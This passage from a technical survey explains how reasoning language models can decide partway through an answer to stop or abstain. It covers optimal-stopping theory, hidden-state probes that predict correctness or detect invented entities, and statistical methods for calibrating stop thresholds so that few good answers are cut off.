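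Shaikh also tested a rule that ignores *w* and compares the fallback with finishing the answer regardless. Its threshold started at 0.828, and it handed over 62% of the questions at the first token. It reached 93.4% accuracy at a cost of 0.129 per question in tokens and fees, whereas the best schedule reached 96.0% at 0.111. Deciding only after the complete answer gave 95.9% accuracy but cost 0.140. A single threshold tuned on the simulated questions did nearly as well as the best schedule, with 95.8% accuracy at 0.111. An operator may therefore be able to use one threshold for all positions, if it is tuned rather than set to r.

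These results depend heavily on the assumed costs and signals. When Shaikh raised the price to 0.02 per token, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 tokens, so the small model should hand over almost everything immediately. The simulated signals also separate right answers from wrong ones within a few tokens, which a real model's signals may not do. Shaikh's test on real code-writing models used a constant threshold, so only the simulation supports changing the threshold as the answer is generated.

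Without Shaikh's assumption, V and the position may not be enough to decide whether to stop. Two prefixes can both have a V of 0.3, even though the next step will probably settle the outcome for one while the other will stay uncertain to the end. If the first prefix is the one in the example, waiting there gains 0.125, not counting the extra tokens. Waiting at the second gains nothing, but a threshold on V treats both the same.

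Ehab and colleagues prove a similar result for early exit, where stopping means answering from the reasoning so far. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, each further token reduces the reward by 0.1, and two prefixes are equally likely, each with a 1% chance that an immediate answer would be right. One more token makes the answer certainly right after the first prefix, but nine more tokens leave it wrong after the second. The best rule continues only after the first prefix and earns 0.455 on average, while no fixed threshold on the chance of being right earns more than 0.01. They can make the ratio between these two averages as large as they like by changing the numbers.

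They then trained a rule to weigh accuracy against length directly. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it cut the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 1,325 tokens, with 78.1% of the answers right. A fixed threshold on a probe's estimate of correctness used 2,247 tokens and got 76.9% right. On gpt-oss-20b, the trained rule used fewer tokens than the threshold (728 against 1,055) but was less accurate (89.4% against 92.0%). The theorem therefore shows how badly a fixed threshold can do, but the gap is usually less extreme.

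Looking one step ahead gives the best stopping rule in problems where, once stopping beats going one step further, it continues to do so at every later step. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* covers this case. Corollary 4.6 relies on the similar idea that waiting gains nothing if a trace that falls below r never comes back.

Other applications to language models involve several attempts at a task. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each new response as a closed box that costs money to open. The decision-maker can keep the best reward found so far, and another box is worth opening if the expected improvement exceeds the cost. The break-even cost in the example comes from the same calculation. The fallback is the reward already in hand, and a quarter chance of improving on it by 0.5 is worth 0.125. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining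 Foundation Models* (2026) applies the theory to a model that repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best version. Another attempt can't make that version worse, so the reason to stop is the cost of continuing.

*GainCtrl* (2026) describes a controller that predicts the remaining gain from an agent's current attempt and stops when the prediction falls to a threshold. Its designers choose the threshold that uses the fewest tokens while keeping the loss of quality on recorded runs within a set allowance, rather than assigning a penalty to each token. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two kinds of error separately, with one loss for giving up too soon and another for wasted steps.

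### Hidden reasoning, streamed answers and long texts

If the model reasons out of the user's sight, a wrong step does no harm until an answer relies on it. Waiting uses only computation and time, so c is small and the system can let a doubtful trace run for a while. The time can still matter more than the computation, because a user who waits a minute for the reasoning and is then passed to a human reviewer has to wait for both.

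A streamed answer appears on the screen as the model writes it, so waiting can also expose the user to false text. Suppose the second step in the example shows the user a false claim whenever the repair fails, which is three times in four. If the operator puts the damage from reading that claim at 0.2, the expected damage is 0.15, which is more than the 0.125 gained by waiting. The system should then stop at V = 0.3 even if computation is free. If the damage is only 0.1, the expected damage is 0.075 and the system should continue. Exposure to false text can therefore matter more than the cost of tokens, especially when the text could do harm.

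When an answer is streamed, the user can already see part of it by the time the model stops. Saying "I don't know" after three confident sentences may help less than saying it at the start, because the user may go on believing those sentences.

A right-or-wrong score suits a long factual text poorly, because part of the text can be useful by itself. Davidov and colleagues note that their results up to Proposition 4.9 also hold for other bounded rewards, so an operator could score such a text statement by statement. For example, each statement in a ten-statement biography could be worth 0.1 if it is true and −0.1 if it is false. If the first five are true and each of the rest has a 40% chance of being true, stopping and keeping the first five scores 0.5, while finishing has an expected score of 0.4. The system should stop, even though the complete text would also have a positive expected score.

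If stopping instead means deleting the first half and replying "I don't know", which is worth perhaps 0.1, the system should finish the biography. The right time to stop therefore depends on what happens to the text already written. This supports the prefix-dependent fallback value that Davidov and colleagues propose, because stopping is worth more with every true statement the user can keep.

If the user sees nothing until the end, the system can write all ten statements, check them and delete the doubtful ones. The only drawbacks are the extra tokens and the delay. But if the system streams the answer, showing each statement as the model writes it, a false one may mislead the reader before the system can remove it.

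## Measuring risk while the answer is being written

Every rule so far compares a number with a threshold, and the examples assumed that the number was V. A real system has to estimate V from something observable, such as the model's hidden states, the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or the text itself. Some methods predict whether the finished answer will be right, while others judge whether the latest statement is false or whether the question can be answered.

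Researchers usually score such a signal by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only ranking, so a signal that gave every right answer 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01 would have an AUC of 1, although its scores would be useless as probabilities. A system that compares its estimate with the fallback value r also needs calibrated scores, which means, for example, that about 70% of answers scored 0.7 are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and actual success rate across groups of answers with similar scores.

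### Predicting the final outcome

Davidov and colleagues estimate V with a two-layer network that takes the last layer's hidden state at the current token and outputs a number between 0 and 1. To train it, they let the language model finish many answers and check each one against the known solution. They label every prefix of a trace 1 if the trace ended right and 0 if it ended wrong. In the pencil trace that ends at 300, even the prefixes before the slip get a 0, although V was still 0.9 there.

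These labels look wrong one at a time, but they average out correctly. Suppose that many traces pass through the same prefix and that a share p of them end right. The probe must output a single number q for that prefix, because the hidden state is the same every time. The training loss, called cross-entropy, is −log q for a trace that ends right and −log(1 − q) for one that ends wrong. Averaged over the traces through this prefix, it is

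−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

The derivative of this expression with respect to q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only at q = p. Here p is the chance that an answer with this prefix ends up correct, which is V. After the slip in the pencil sum, where V is 0.1, an output of 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.33 with natural logarithms, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.47 for an overconfident output of 0.01.

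Proposition B.2 in the paper states this result for all prefixes at once. It assumes that some setting of the probe's parameters matches V everywhere, and it concerns the average over all traces the model could write. In real training data, most long prefixes occur only once, so the probe has to generalize from prefixes with similar hidden states. If it can't distinguish two prefixes, its best output for both is an average of their values. The 300 tokens of one trace also share a single outcome, so labelling every token adds less information than the number of labels suggests.

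The probe adds roughly 10,000 parameters to a model with billions, so running it at every token takes almost no extra computation. Training took Davidov and colleagues 10 to 40 hours, compared with 2 to 4 hours for a probe trained on the first token only. The method also needs questions with checkable answers and access to the hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model don't normally give customers.

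A probe trained on GSM8K's grade-school problems did almost as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger when the OlympiadBench probe was tested on GSM8K. Davidov and colleagues also added random noise to the estimates. When the noise was as large as the spread of the traces' lowest estimates, selective accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1% to 2%, and when they doubled the noise, it fell by 7% to 9%. Noise reduced accuracy more on the competition problems. Random noise is a fairly mild test, though, because a real probe can make systematic errors, such as overrating every question of an unfamiliar type.

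### Checking the answer reached so far

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a similar probe to predict whether the answer the model has just reached is right. They split the reasoning wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each piece and compare it with the correct answer.

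This label differs from Davidov and colleagues' whenever the model changes its answer. Suppose the correct answer is 320, and a trace reaches 300, continues with "wait", and ends at 320. At 300, Zhang and colleagues' label is 0 because the current answer is wrong, while Davidov and colleagues' label is 1 because the final answer is right. A system that abstained on a low score from Zhang and colleagues' probe could therefore stop the model just before it corrected its answer. Zhang and colleagues designed the probe for early exit, where the current answer is what matters.

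Each probe generally had an AUC above 0.7 on the kind of question it was trained on, and the best was above 0.9. The probes' probabilities were less reliable on unfamiliar questions. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on logic puzzles reached an AUC of 0.81 on AIME competition problems, so it ranked the answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME. But its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe, meaning its probabilities were off by about 31 percentage points on average. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, though even the probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67.

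### Spotting invented names, dates and citations

A long factual text mixes true and false statements, so a single right-or-wrong label doesn't suit it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts whether each token belongs to an invented entity, such as a fabricated name, date or citation.

Several models were asked for answers full of specific details. To label these answers, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search picked out the entities and marked each one as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. Any entity not marked as supported counts as invented, so a true but obscure fact can be labelled a hallucination if the search doesn't confirm it.

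The simplest version of their detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it to a probability. Training it token by token has a drawback. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, only the last digits may be false, but every token in the phrase has the label "invented". Obeso and colleagues therefore add a span-maximum loss, which compares the label of the whole phrase with the highest score of any token in it:

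loss = (1 − ω) × token-by-token loss + ω × loss on each phrase's highest score

The second part is small when at least one token in an invented entity scores high, or when every token in a true entity scores low. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative ones.

On long texts by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Adding adapters (small trainable additions to the model's layers) raised it to 0.90. Semantic entropy reached only 0.71 and needs several extra generations. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. The probe's advantage is smaller on short trivia answers, where a simple measure of Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about each token had an AUC of 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92.

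Even an AUC of 0.90 allows many mistakes. The version with adapters caught 72% of the invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. In a text with 40 true names and dates and 10 invented ones, it would flag about seven of the invented ones and four of the true ones. These false flags are a serious problem if one flag is enough to end the answer.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 84% of 50 entities. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia. The labelling system found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

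The linear probe doesn't change the model's text, but adapters can. A training penalty for drifting from the original model kept this effect small. With it, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.89, and GPT-4.1 picked its answers over the original model's 52.8% of the time. Adapted probes also worked on text by other models, with an AUC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on their own model's text. Someone using a closed model could therefore pass its answers through an open model with a probe, but would also have to run that second model.

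The method is weaker at detecting false relations between real things, such as crediting one real scientist with another's discovery. It is also less of a forecast than an estimate of V is, because it measures whether the current words are false. A system that streams its answer would have to hold back the last few tokens until the probe had scored them, or a false date could appear on the screen.

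### Asking for a trial answer

Another way to check progress is to interrupt the reasoning and ask for an answer. The system appends the marker that ends the reasoning, lets the model write a trial answer, and records the model's confidence in that answer. It can then discard the trial answer and resume the reasoning from where it stopped. This requires control over how the model generates text and usually access to the token probabilities, but not the hidden states.

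One measure of confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens of the trial answer. Another is the entropy of the possible answers, −Σ p·log₂ p, which grows as probability spreads out among them. If the model gives 320 a probability of 90% and 300 a probability of 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 1 bit.

Every check uses extra tokens, especially if the system samples several trial answers. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, do this sampling during training instead. At selected points in each training trace, they sample several forced answers and label the point with the share that are right, so three out of eight gives 0.375. They then train a two-layer probe to predict these labels, so that a running system can estimate the share without writing trial answers.

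This label is the chance that an immediate answer would be right, which can be far from V. Ten tokens into a hard problem, a forced answer is probably wrong even if the model would solve it after another thousand. A system that compared this chance with r would abandon many good traces near the start. Running each sampled continuation to its natural end would estimate V, but it would take many more tokens.

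Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama-3.1-8B while it was writing and told it to give its answer in two or three words. Halfway through its text on olympiad problems, this forced answer matched the final one 28% of the time. Even after 99% of the text, it matched only 57% of the time. The instruction itself may have caused some of the mismatch, since the model wasn't trained to answer this way.

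High confidence in a trial answer can also be misplaced, as the tests of early exit showed. Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't reliably fix this. On the 2025 AIME problems, Wang and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.32 for stated confidence, 0.43 for token probabilities and 0.12 for their probe. On the easier MATH-500, stated confidence had the lowest error, at 0.065 against 0.087 and 0.133. Each signal came from a model with different training, so training may explain some of these differences.

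### Words of doubt

Reasoning models often write that something is missing from a question and then answer it anyway. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* describes a signal based on such remarks. The researchers took 400 GSM8K problems and paired each with a version that lacked necessary information. They collected traces from four reasoning models and trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart by the phrases in the traces. They kept 102 phrases that were consistently useful and plainly expressed doubt, such as "impossible to determine".

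The signal can be as simple as the number of these phrases so far divided by the number of tokens so far. Four phrases in the first 500 tokens give a score of 0.008. Computing the score takes only a text search, so the method works with a closed model as long as the model's reasoning is visible. A stop is also easy to explain, because the operator can see which phrases caused it.

But the signal is meant to detect ill-posed questions, not wrong answers in general. If "240 + 100 = 340" is the wrong calculation for a problem but the model writes it without any words of doubt, this method would miss the mistake.

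The researchers compared several signals on 12 models. They set each threshold using the models' traces on ordinary GSM8K problems. They then tested it on similar problems from GSM-MC and on mathematics questions from the exam collection MMLU. The table shows the share of questions on which each signal stopped the reasoning.

| Signal | GSM-MC, answerable | GSM-MC, ill-posed | MMLU, answerable | MMLU, ill-posed |
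|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 4.5% | 32.2% | 12.9% | 39.9% |
| Confidence in a trial answer | 5.1% | 37.3% | 20.2% | 52.6% |
| Entropy of trial answers | 4.8% | 44.9% | 2.6% | 15.3% |
| Words of doubt | 5.4% | 70.9% | 2.6% | 75.3% |

Words of doubt did best on both sets. The comparison favours them somewhat, since the researchers chose the phrases to detect ill-posed questions, while confidence in a trial answer is mainly used for early exit.

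They also tested linear probes trained to recognize ill-posed questions from the hidden states of four models. On MMLU, the probe for DeepSeek-14B stopped the model on 98% of the ill-posed questions but also on 31% of the answerable ones. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 95% and 41%. Using words of doubt as the signal stopped these two models on 76% and 86% of the ill-posed questions, but on only 3% and 6% of the answerable ones. The researchers suspect that the probes learned features of the GSM8K training problems that don't carry over to other questions.

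A phrase list can't detect doubt that the model doesn't write down. To see how much the text reveals, the researchers trained classifiers directly on labelled traces from the test sets. The phrase list caught about 82% to 85% as many ill-posed questions as those classifiers did. The list also worked poorly on short traces because the system checked only once every 250 tokens. On UMWP, a set with many short traces, the system stopped on just 49% of the ill-posed questions.

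### How early the signs appear

If a trace shows signs of failure only near its end, stopping it then saves little computation. In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024), Manvi, Singh and Ermon trained a language model to predict, partway through an answer, whether starting again would give a better one. When the model was generating several answers to the same prompt, these predictions could be used to drop 50% to 75% of the answers early, with little loss of quality.

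Afzal and colleagues' probes could predict success before the first token, and much of the information needed to do so is in the wording of the question. The researchers also trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict success from the text alone. For Llama's answers to olympiad problems, BERT was right 69% of the time and the probe 76%. On Chinese school exams, the figures were 66% and 69%.

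Later studies of reasoning models also found early signs. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the AUC of early predictions stayed above 0.84 even when the comparison included only long traces. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.787 from the hidden state after the first reasoning step, 98% of the AUC from the whole trace. For DS-R1-7B, a model trained for long reasoning, the AUC after the first step was only 0.686.

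Mistakes also tend to come early. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (*Dissecting Failure Dynamics*, 2026) divides traces into segments and marks each one as valid or invalid.

More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid happened in the first 30% of the trace. A trace can still recover after such a change, so this doesn't show that a system could safely stop 85% of failing traces that early.

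Other outcomes are harder to predict, such as whether a model's reasoning will reach an end at all. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes probes for predicting this, but their AUC was between 0.56 and 0.62 at every position tested. Simple text statistics did about as badly, and a sample of 200 traces was too small to confirm that the probes were better.

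Training for long reasoning may also move some of the information from the prompt into the trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares how well probes can predict different models' final answers, whether right or wrong, before the models start to reason. On all but one dataset, the probes did considerably worse for the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B than for ordinary models. The paper attributes this to the reasoning model working out most of its answer while writing. If correctness is also harder to predict before such models start to reason, checking only the prompt would miss more, and checks during the answer would be more useful. Evidence on the strongest commercial models is scarce because outside researchers can't normally read their hidden states.

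### Telling a bad attempt from a hard question

A probe may have a high AUC early in an answer only because it detects hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A signal that depends only on the question type has an AUC of 0.90. It gives the good and bad pencil traces the same score because it uses nothing from the answer. Such a signal can support refusing at the start, but it gives no reason to begin answering and stop partway.

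*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measures this effect on 192,315 traces by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It uses the results of other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each trace is correct, though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This prediction uses neither the trace nor the question's text, but its AUC was 0.873. Published AUCs for probes on hidden states range from 0.79 to 0.95, so many of these results may mostly reflect the difficulty of the problems. On graduate-level science questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B, the same kind of prediction reached 0.917.

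Difficulty also explains why the probe in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* seemed to get worse later in the answers. The answers to easy questions had ended by then, which left mostly hard questions in the sample. Among questions of similar difficulty, the probe's accuracy hardly changed with position in the answer.

A better test for mid-answer abstention compares right and wrong traces for the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) uses this test and finds that its results differ from those of the usual comparison across questions. Early hidden states could predict success even when the model couldn't yet answer correctly if forced to, which again suggests that these states partly reflect the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that early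 hidden states could still help to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, even though they added little across questions once the prediction accounted for difficulty.

Labels based on the final outcome, like those of Davidov and colleagues, also give a probe no information about where a trace went wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes this point and trains probes on the share of continuations sampled from a prefix that reach the right answer. That share is a direct estimate of V at the prefix, but it takes far more computation to produce than one label for the whole trace.

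Davidov and colleagues' experiments partly control for difficulty, because one baseline is a probe of the same design that uses only the prompt. But a hidden state from later in the answer may also give a better estimate of the question's difficulty than one from the prompt, so if their probe outperforms the prompt-only one, that doesn't prove it has detected a mistake in the trace.

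## Setting the threshold so that few good answers are cut off

If a probe's output were exactly V, an operator could use the fallback value r as the threshold. Real scores are noisy, and some, such as the density of doubtful phrases, aren't probabilities. The operator therefore has to use recorded traces to choose a threshold that meets some target. The target might be an abstention rate or a false-stop rate, which is the share of good answers that the system cuts off. In the earlier table of 100 pencil questions, the system stopped six of the 60 answers that would have been right, so its false-stop rate was 10%.

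### Why frequent checks need a stricter threshold

Suppose a system checks a 10,000-token trace every 250 tokens, which makes 40 checks, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a good answer. If the checks are independent, a good answer has only a 13% chance (0.95^40) of passing all 40. The system would stop 87% of good answers, even though each check seems fairly reliable.

To keep the total at 5%, each check can have a false-alarm rate of only

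1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/40) = 0.0013

or about 0.13%. This adjustment is called the Šidák correction. It assumes independent checks, but the prefix at 500 tokens contains the prefix at 250, so the two scores tend to agree. If all 40 checks always agreed, the total would be 5% without any correction. Real traces usually fall between these extremes, so the correction tends to be stricter than necessary, and an overly strict threshold lets more bad answers through.

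The false alarms accumulate because the score is noisy. If the values of V were exact, less than a fraction r of the traces the system stopped would have ended correctly, no matter how often it checked.

### Stopping a chosen share of answers

A system that stops at the first estimate below a threshold stops a trace exactly when the lowest estimate in that trace is below the threshold. An operator can therefore reduce each trace to one number, and doesn't need to know how the checks are correlated. To stop 10% of answers, the steps are:

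1. Let the model finish its answers to 1,000 prompts like those it will receive in use.
2. Run the probe at every token and record the lowest estimate of V in each trace.
3. Sort these 1,000 numbers and use the 101st smallest as the threshold.

If there are no ties, 100 of the recorded traces fall below that threshold, so about 10% of new traces should too. Davidov and colleagues likewise set their threshold at a quantile of the estimates on held-out data. Their actual abstention rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

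This procedure needs no right-or-wrong labels beyond those used to train the probe. Only the order of the estimates matters, so if a probe halved every probability, the threshold would halve too and the system would stop the same traces. The method suits an operator whose human reviewers can handle one question in ten.

It doesn't limit false stops, though. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, gets 87% of GSM8K problems right. When Davidov and colleagues stopped 10% of its answers, 92% of the rest were right. That left about 83 right answers per 100 prompts instead of 87, so roughly four of every ten stops cut off a right answer.

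Whether those stops were worthwhile depends on the fallback. Davidov and colleagues estimate the fallback value that a threshold implies. They use isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve to the probe's estimates and the observed success rates. Suppose traces with an estimate of 0.3 end right 45% of the time. A threshold of 0.3 then implies a fallback value of r = 0.45. If the fallback is worth only 0.2, the operator should lower the threshold, even if that leaves the reviewers with time to spare.

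### Capping false stops

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* describes a method called Maxwise that limits the false-stop rate directly. It uses a risk score, where higher means worse, and a calibration set that contains only good traces. With 99 traces and a cap of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Score each trace at the positions where the running system will check, and record the highest score.
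2. Sort the 99 maxima from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold.
3. Stop a new trace as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

We can prove the guarantee by ranking the maximum of a new good trace together with the other 99 maxima. If all the traces come from the same source, the new maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. To exceed the threshold, it must be larger than at least 95 of the others, so its rank must be 96 or higher. Only five of the 100 ranks qualify, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%.

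For *n* traces and a cap of α, the threshold is the maximum at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than 19 traces and a 5% cap, that position is past the end of the list, so the system never stops an answer early. This way of setting the threshold is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the ranks of past examples to give guarantees about new ones. The proof holds for any score and any number of checks.

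The 5% false-stop rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so a particular set can give a worse threshold. If there are no ties, about 45% of sets of 99 traces lead to a true false-stop rate above 5%, and about one in 40 leads to a rate above 10%. A larger set reduces this variation. The paper's experiments used 200 GSM8K questions for calibration.

The cap is also an average over questions. If a fifth of the good answers are to long problems and all the false stops fall on them, a 5% cap lets the system cut off a quarter of them.

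In this study, a good trace is one that responds to an answerable question. Stopping on such a question counts as a false stop even if the model would have answered it wrongly. An operator concerned mainly with wrong answers would instead calibrate on traces that ended in a correct answer. In either case, the calibration set needs no bad examples, which helps because users can write faulty questions in ways nobody foresaw.

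A drawback of using the maximum is that one noisy reading can determine a trace's score. Early in a trace, the model may consider many possible answers even when the question is sound, so the entropy of its trial answers is high. If those early readings counted, almost every good trace would have a high maximum, and the threshold would have to be too high to stop many bad ones. For signals based on trial answers, the researchers therefore ignored readings before a certain point, chosen using separate training traces.

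The density of doubtful phrases is unstable at the start of an answer for a similar reason. One phrase in the first 100 tokens gives the same density as ten in the first 1,000. When the researchers checked every 100 tokens instead of every 250, Maxwise caught more ill-posed questions but also stopped noticeably more good answers on the test sets.

With words of doubt as the signal and a target false-stop rate of 5%, the average rate over 12 models was between 2.6% and 5.5% on four sets of mathematics questions. Some models had higher rates, such as MiMo-7B, which the system stopped on 14% of the answerable questions in UMWP, the set with many short traces. On the ill-posed questions, Maxwise saved 41% to 70% of the tokens, depending on the set.

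### Testing the gaps between doubts

The same paper offers a second rule, which treats doubtful phrases as a renewal process, meaning a series of events separated by random gaps. The operator measures the gaps in good traces and computes their average μ and standard deviation σ, both in tokens. After *t* tokens, a good trace should contain about *t*/μ phrases, with a variance of about *t*σ²/μ³. The system then computes

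Z = (phrases so far − *t*/μ) / √(*t*σ²/μ³)

and stops if Z is higher than chance would normally produce in a good trace.

Suppose μ and σ are both 400 tokens. After 2,000 tokens, a good trace should contain about five phrases, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If this were the only check, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean stopping when Z exceeds 1.64, which takes nine phrases. To keep the rate at 5% across 40 checks, the Šidák correction raises the threshold to 3.02, which takes 12 phrases.

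The guarantee is approximate, partly because the formula assumes a long trace with independent gaps. Phrases of doubt may cluster, and the first check comes after only 250 tokens. In the example, four phrases by that point would stop the trace. Even if the phrases came at random, that would happen in about 0.39% of good traces, three times the 0.13% that the correction allows.

The correction also requires the maximum number of checks, but nobody knows in advance how long a trace will be. The researchers based the number on the median length of the calibration traces, so long traces go through more checks than the correction allows for. This choice mattered little. The average false-stop rate was 2.1% with the median, 2.4% with the 25th percentile and 1.9% with the 75th.

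In the experiments, this approximate test was more cautious than Maxwise. Its average false-stop rate was between 0.8% and 3.8% on the four mathematics sets. It caught slightly fewer ill-posed questions, for example 66% on MMLU compared with 75% for Maxwise. But its false-stop rate exceeded the target for some models, and it stopped MiMo-7B on 11% of the answerable questions in UMWP.

### Giving up when confidence doesn't rise

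Because confidence in a trial answer starts low on hard problems, a fixed threshold for giving up would stop either too many good traces or almost nothing. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues address this with two thresholds. If confidence reaches the upper one, the system ends the reasoning and gives the answer, which is early exit. If confidence is at or below the lower one, the system gives up. The lower threshold rises as the model uses its token budget, so the model must become more confident to be allowed to continue:

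lower threshold = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(tokens used − *s*·*B*)))

Here *B* is the token budget, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits the threshold approaches, *s* sets the midpoint of the rise, and *k* sets its steepness. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.001, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A trace with a confidence of 0.3 can therefore continue at 2,000 tokens but not at 5,000.

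Each threshold has its own loss, which measures the harm from stopping there. The upper threshold's loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The lower threshold's loss is the share of the remaining checkpoints, including the current one, at which the trial answer would be right. Suppose the reasoning has ten checkpoints and the system gives up at the fourth. If the trial answer would have been right from the eighth checkpoint on, the loss is 3/7, or 0.43. If it would have been right only at the tenth, the loss is just 1/7, or 0.14, even though the system cut off an answer that would have ended up right.

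A 5% limit on this loss can therefore allow more than 5% false stops. In the extreme case where every false stop comes at the fourth checkpoint and the model would have found the answer at the tenth, the limit would allow false stops on 35% of all questions. An operator who wants to limit false stops should count a loss of 1 whenever the system stops an answer that would have been right.

To choose the thresholds, Wang and colleagues try many settings on questions with known answers. They keep the settings that meet the target for average loss, which they call risk, and choose the one that wastes the least reasoning. Some settings will look safe only by luck, so before comparing the observed loss with the target they add a margin:

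margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of calibration questions and δ is the accepted chance that the true risk is higher than the corrected figure. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can differ from its true value. With 50 questions and δ at 5%, the margin is 0.17, so a setting's observed loss of 3% becomes 20% after correction.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems, with 50 calibration questions and 40 random splits of the data. The true risk consistently stayed below the target with the margin, but often exceeded it without the margin, especially for the lower threshold.

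The formula is valid for one setting chosen in advance. Searching over many settings makes it more likely that one will look good enough by chance. Dividing δ by the number of settings would correct for this, and with 100 settings it would raise the margin in the example to 0.28. Wang and colleagues mention this stricter version but use the simpler one, so the evidence for their procedure comes partly from the test as well as the theorem.

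They also choose the upper threshold first and the lower one afterwards, which can undermine the limit on wrong answers. Suppose the upper threshold alone would give 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the lower threshold then abandons 45 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, 10 of the remaining 55 answers are wrong, or 18% instead of 10%. The error rate rises only if the lower threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

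The benefit of the lower threshold depends on the share of questions the model can't solve. Wang and colleagues combined AIME problems with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and recorded which ones Qwen3-8B could solve with its full budget. They then made test sets with solvable and unsolvable questions in ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3.

At 3:1, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings, and the lower one added little. At 1:1 and 1:3, the upper threshold alone saved few tokens, because the model often used its whole budget without becoming confident enough to answer. Adding the lower threshold clearly reduced token use and kept accuracy similar. Most solvable questions ended at the upper threshold and most unsolvable ones at the lower. The accuracy figures count giving up as a wrong answer, so any fallback better than a wrong answer would increase the benefit.

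### How much data a guarantee needs

Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between 0 and 1, but it is more conservative than necessary when each question's loss is either 0 or 1. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* uses an exact test for that case. The study covers only early exit, so every system gives an answer. The risk it measures is the share of all questions that the model would get right with full reasoning but gets wrong when it stops early.

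The test computes the probability that a system with a true risk of 5% would lose as few calibration questions as the one under test. With 59 questions and no losses, that probability is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the system passes at the 5% level. With 200 questions, it can lose at most four and still pass. If the test used Hoeffding's inequality instead, the system would need 600 questions with no losses to pass.

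At a risk target of 5%, a learned stopping rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens with the exact test. It saved only 0.9% with Hoeffding's inequality, because almost no useful threshold passed.

The study also tests many thresholds efficiently on the same questions. It starts with the most cautious threshold, moves towards the most aggressive one and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The researchers therefore don't have to divide the 5% among all the thresholds. When they divided it for comparison, the average saving fell to 13.8%.

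A much simpler policy cuts every trace at the same length and asks for an answer. With the same 5% risk target, it saved 20.5% of tokens on average over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, only 2.2 percentage points less than the learned rule. The learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more than the simpler policy on mathematics with free-form answers with the two Qwen3 models, but 4.4 to 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with all four models.

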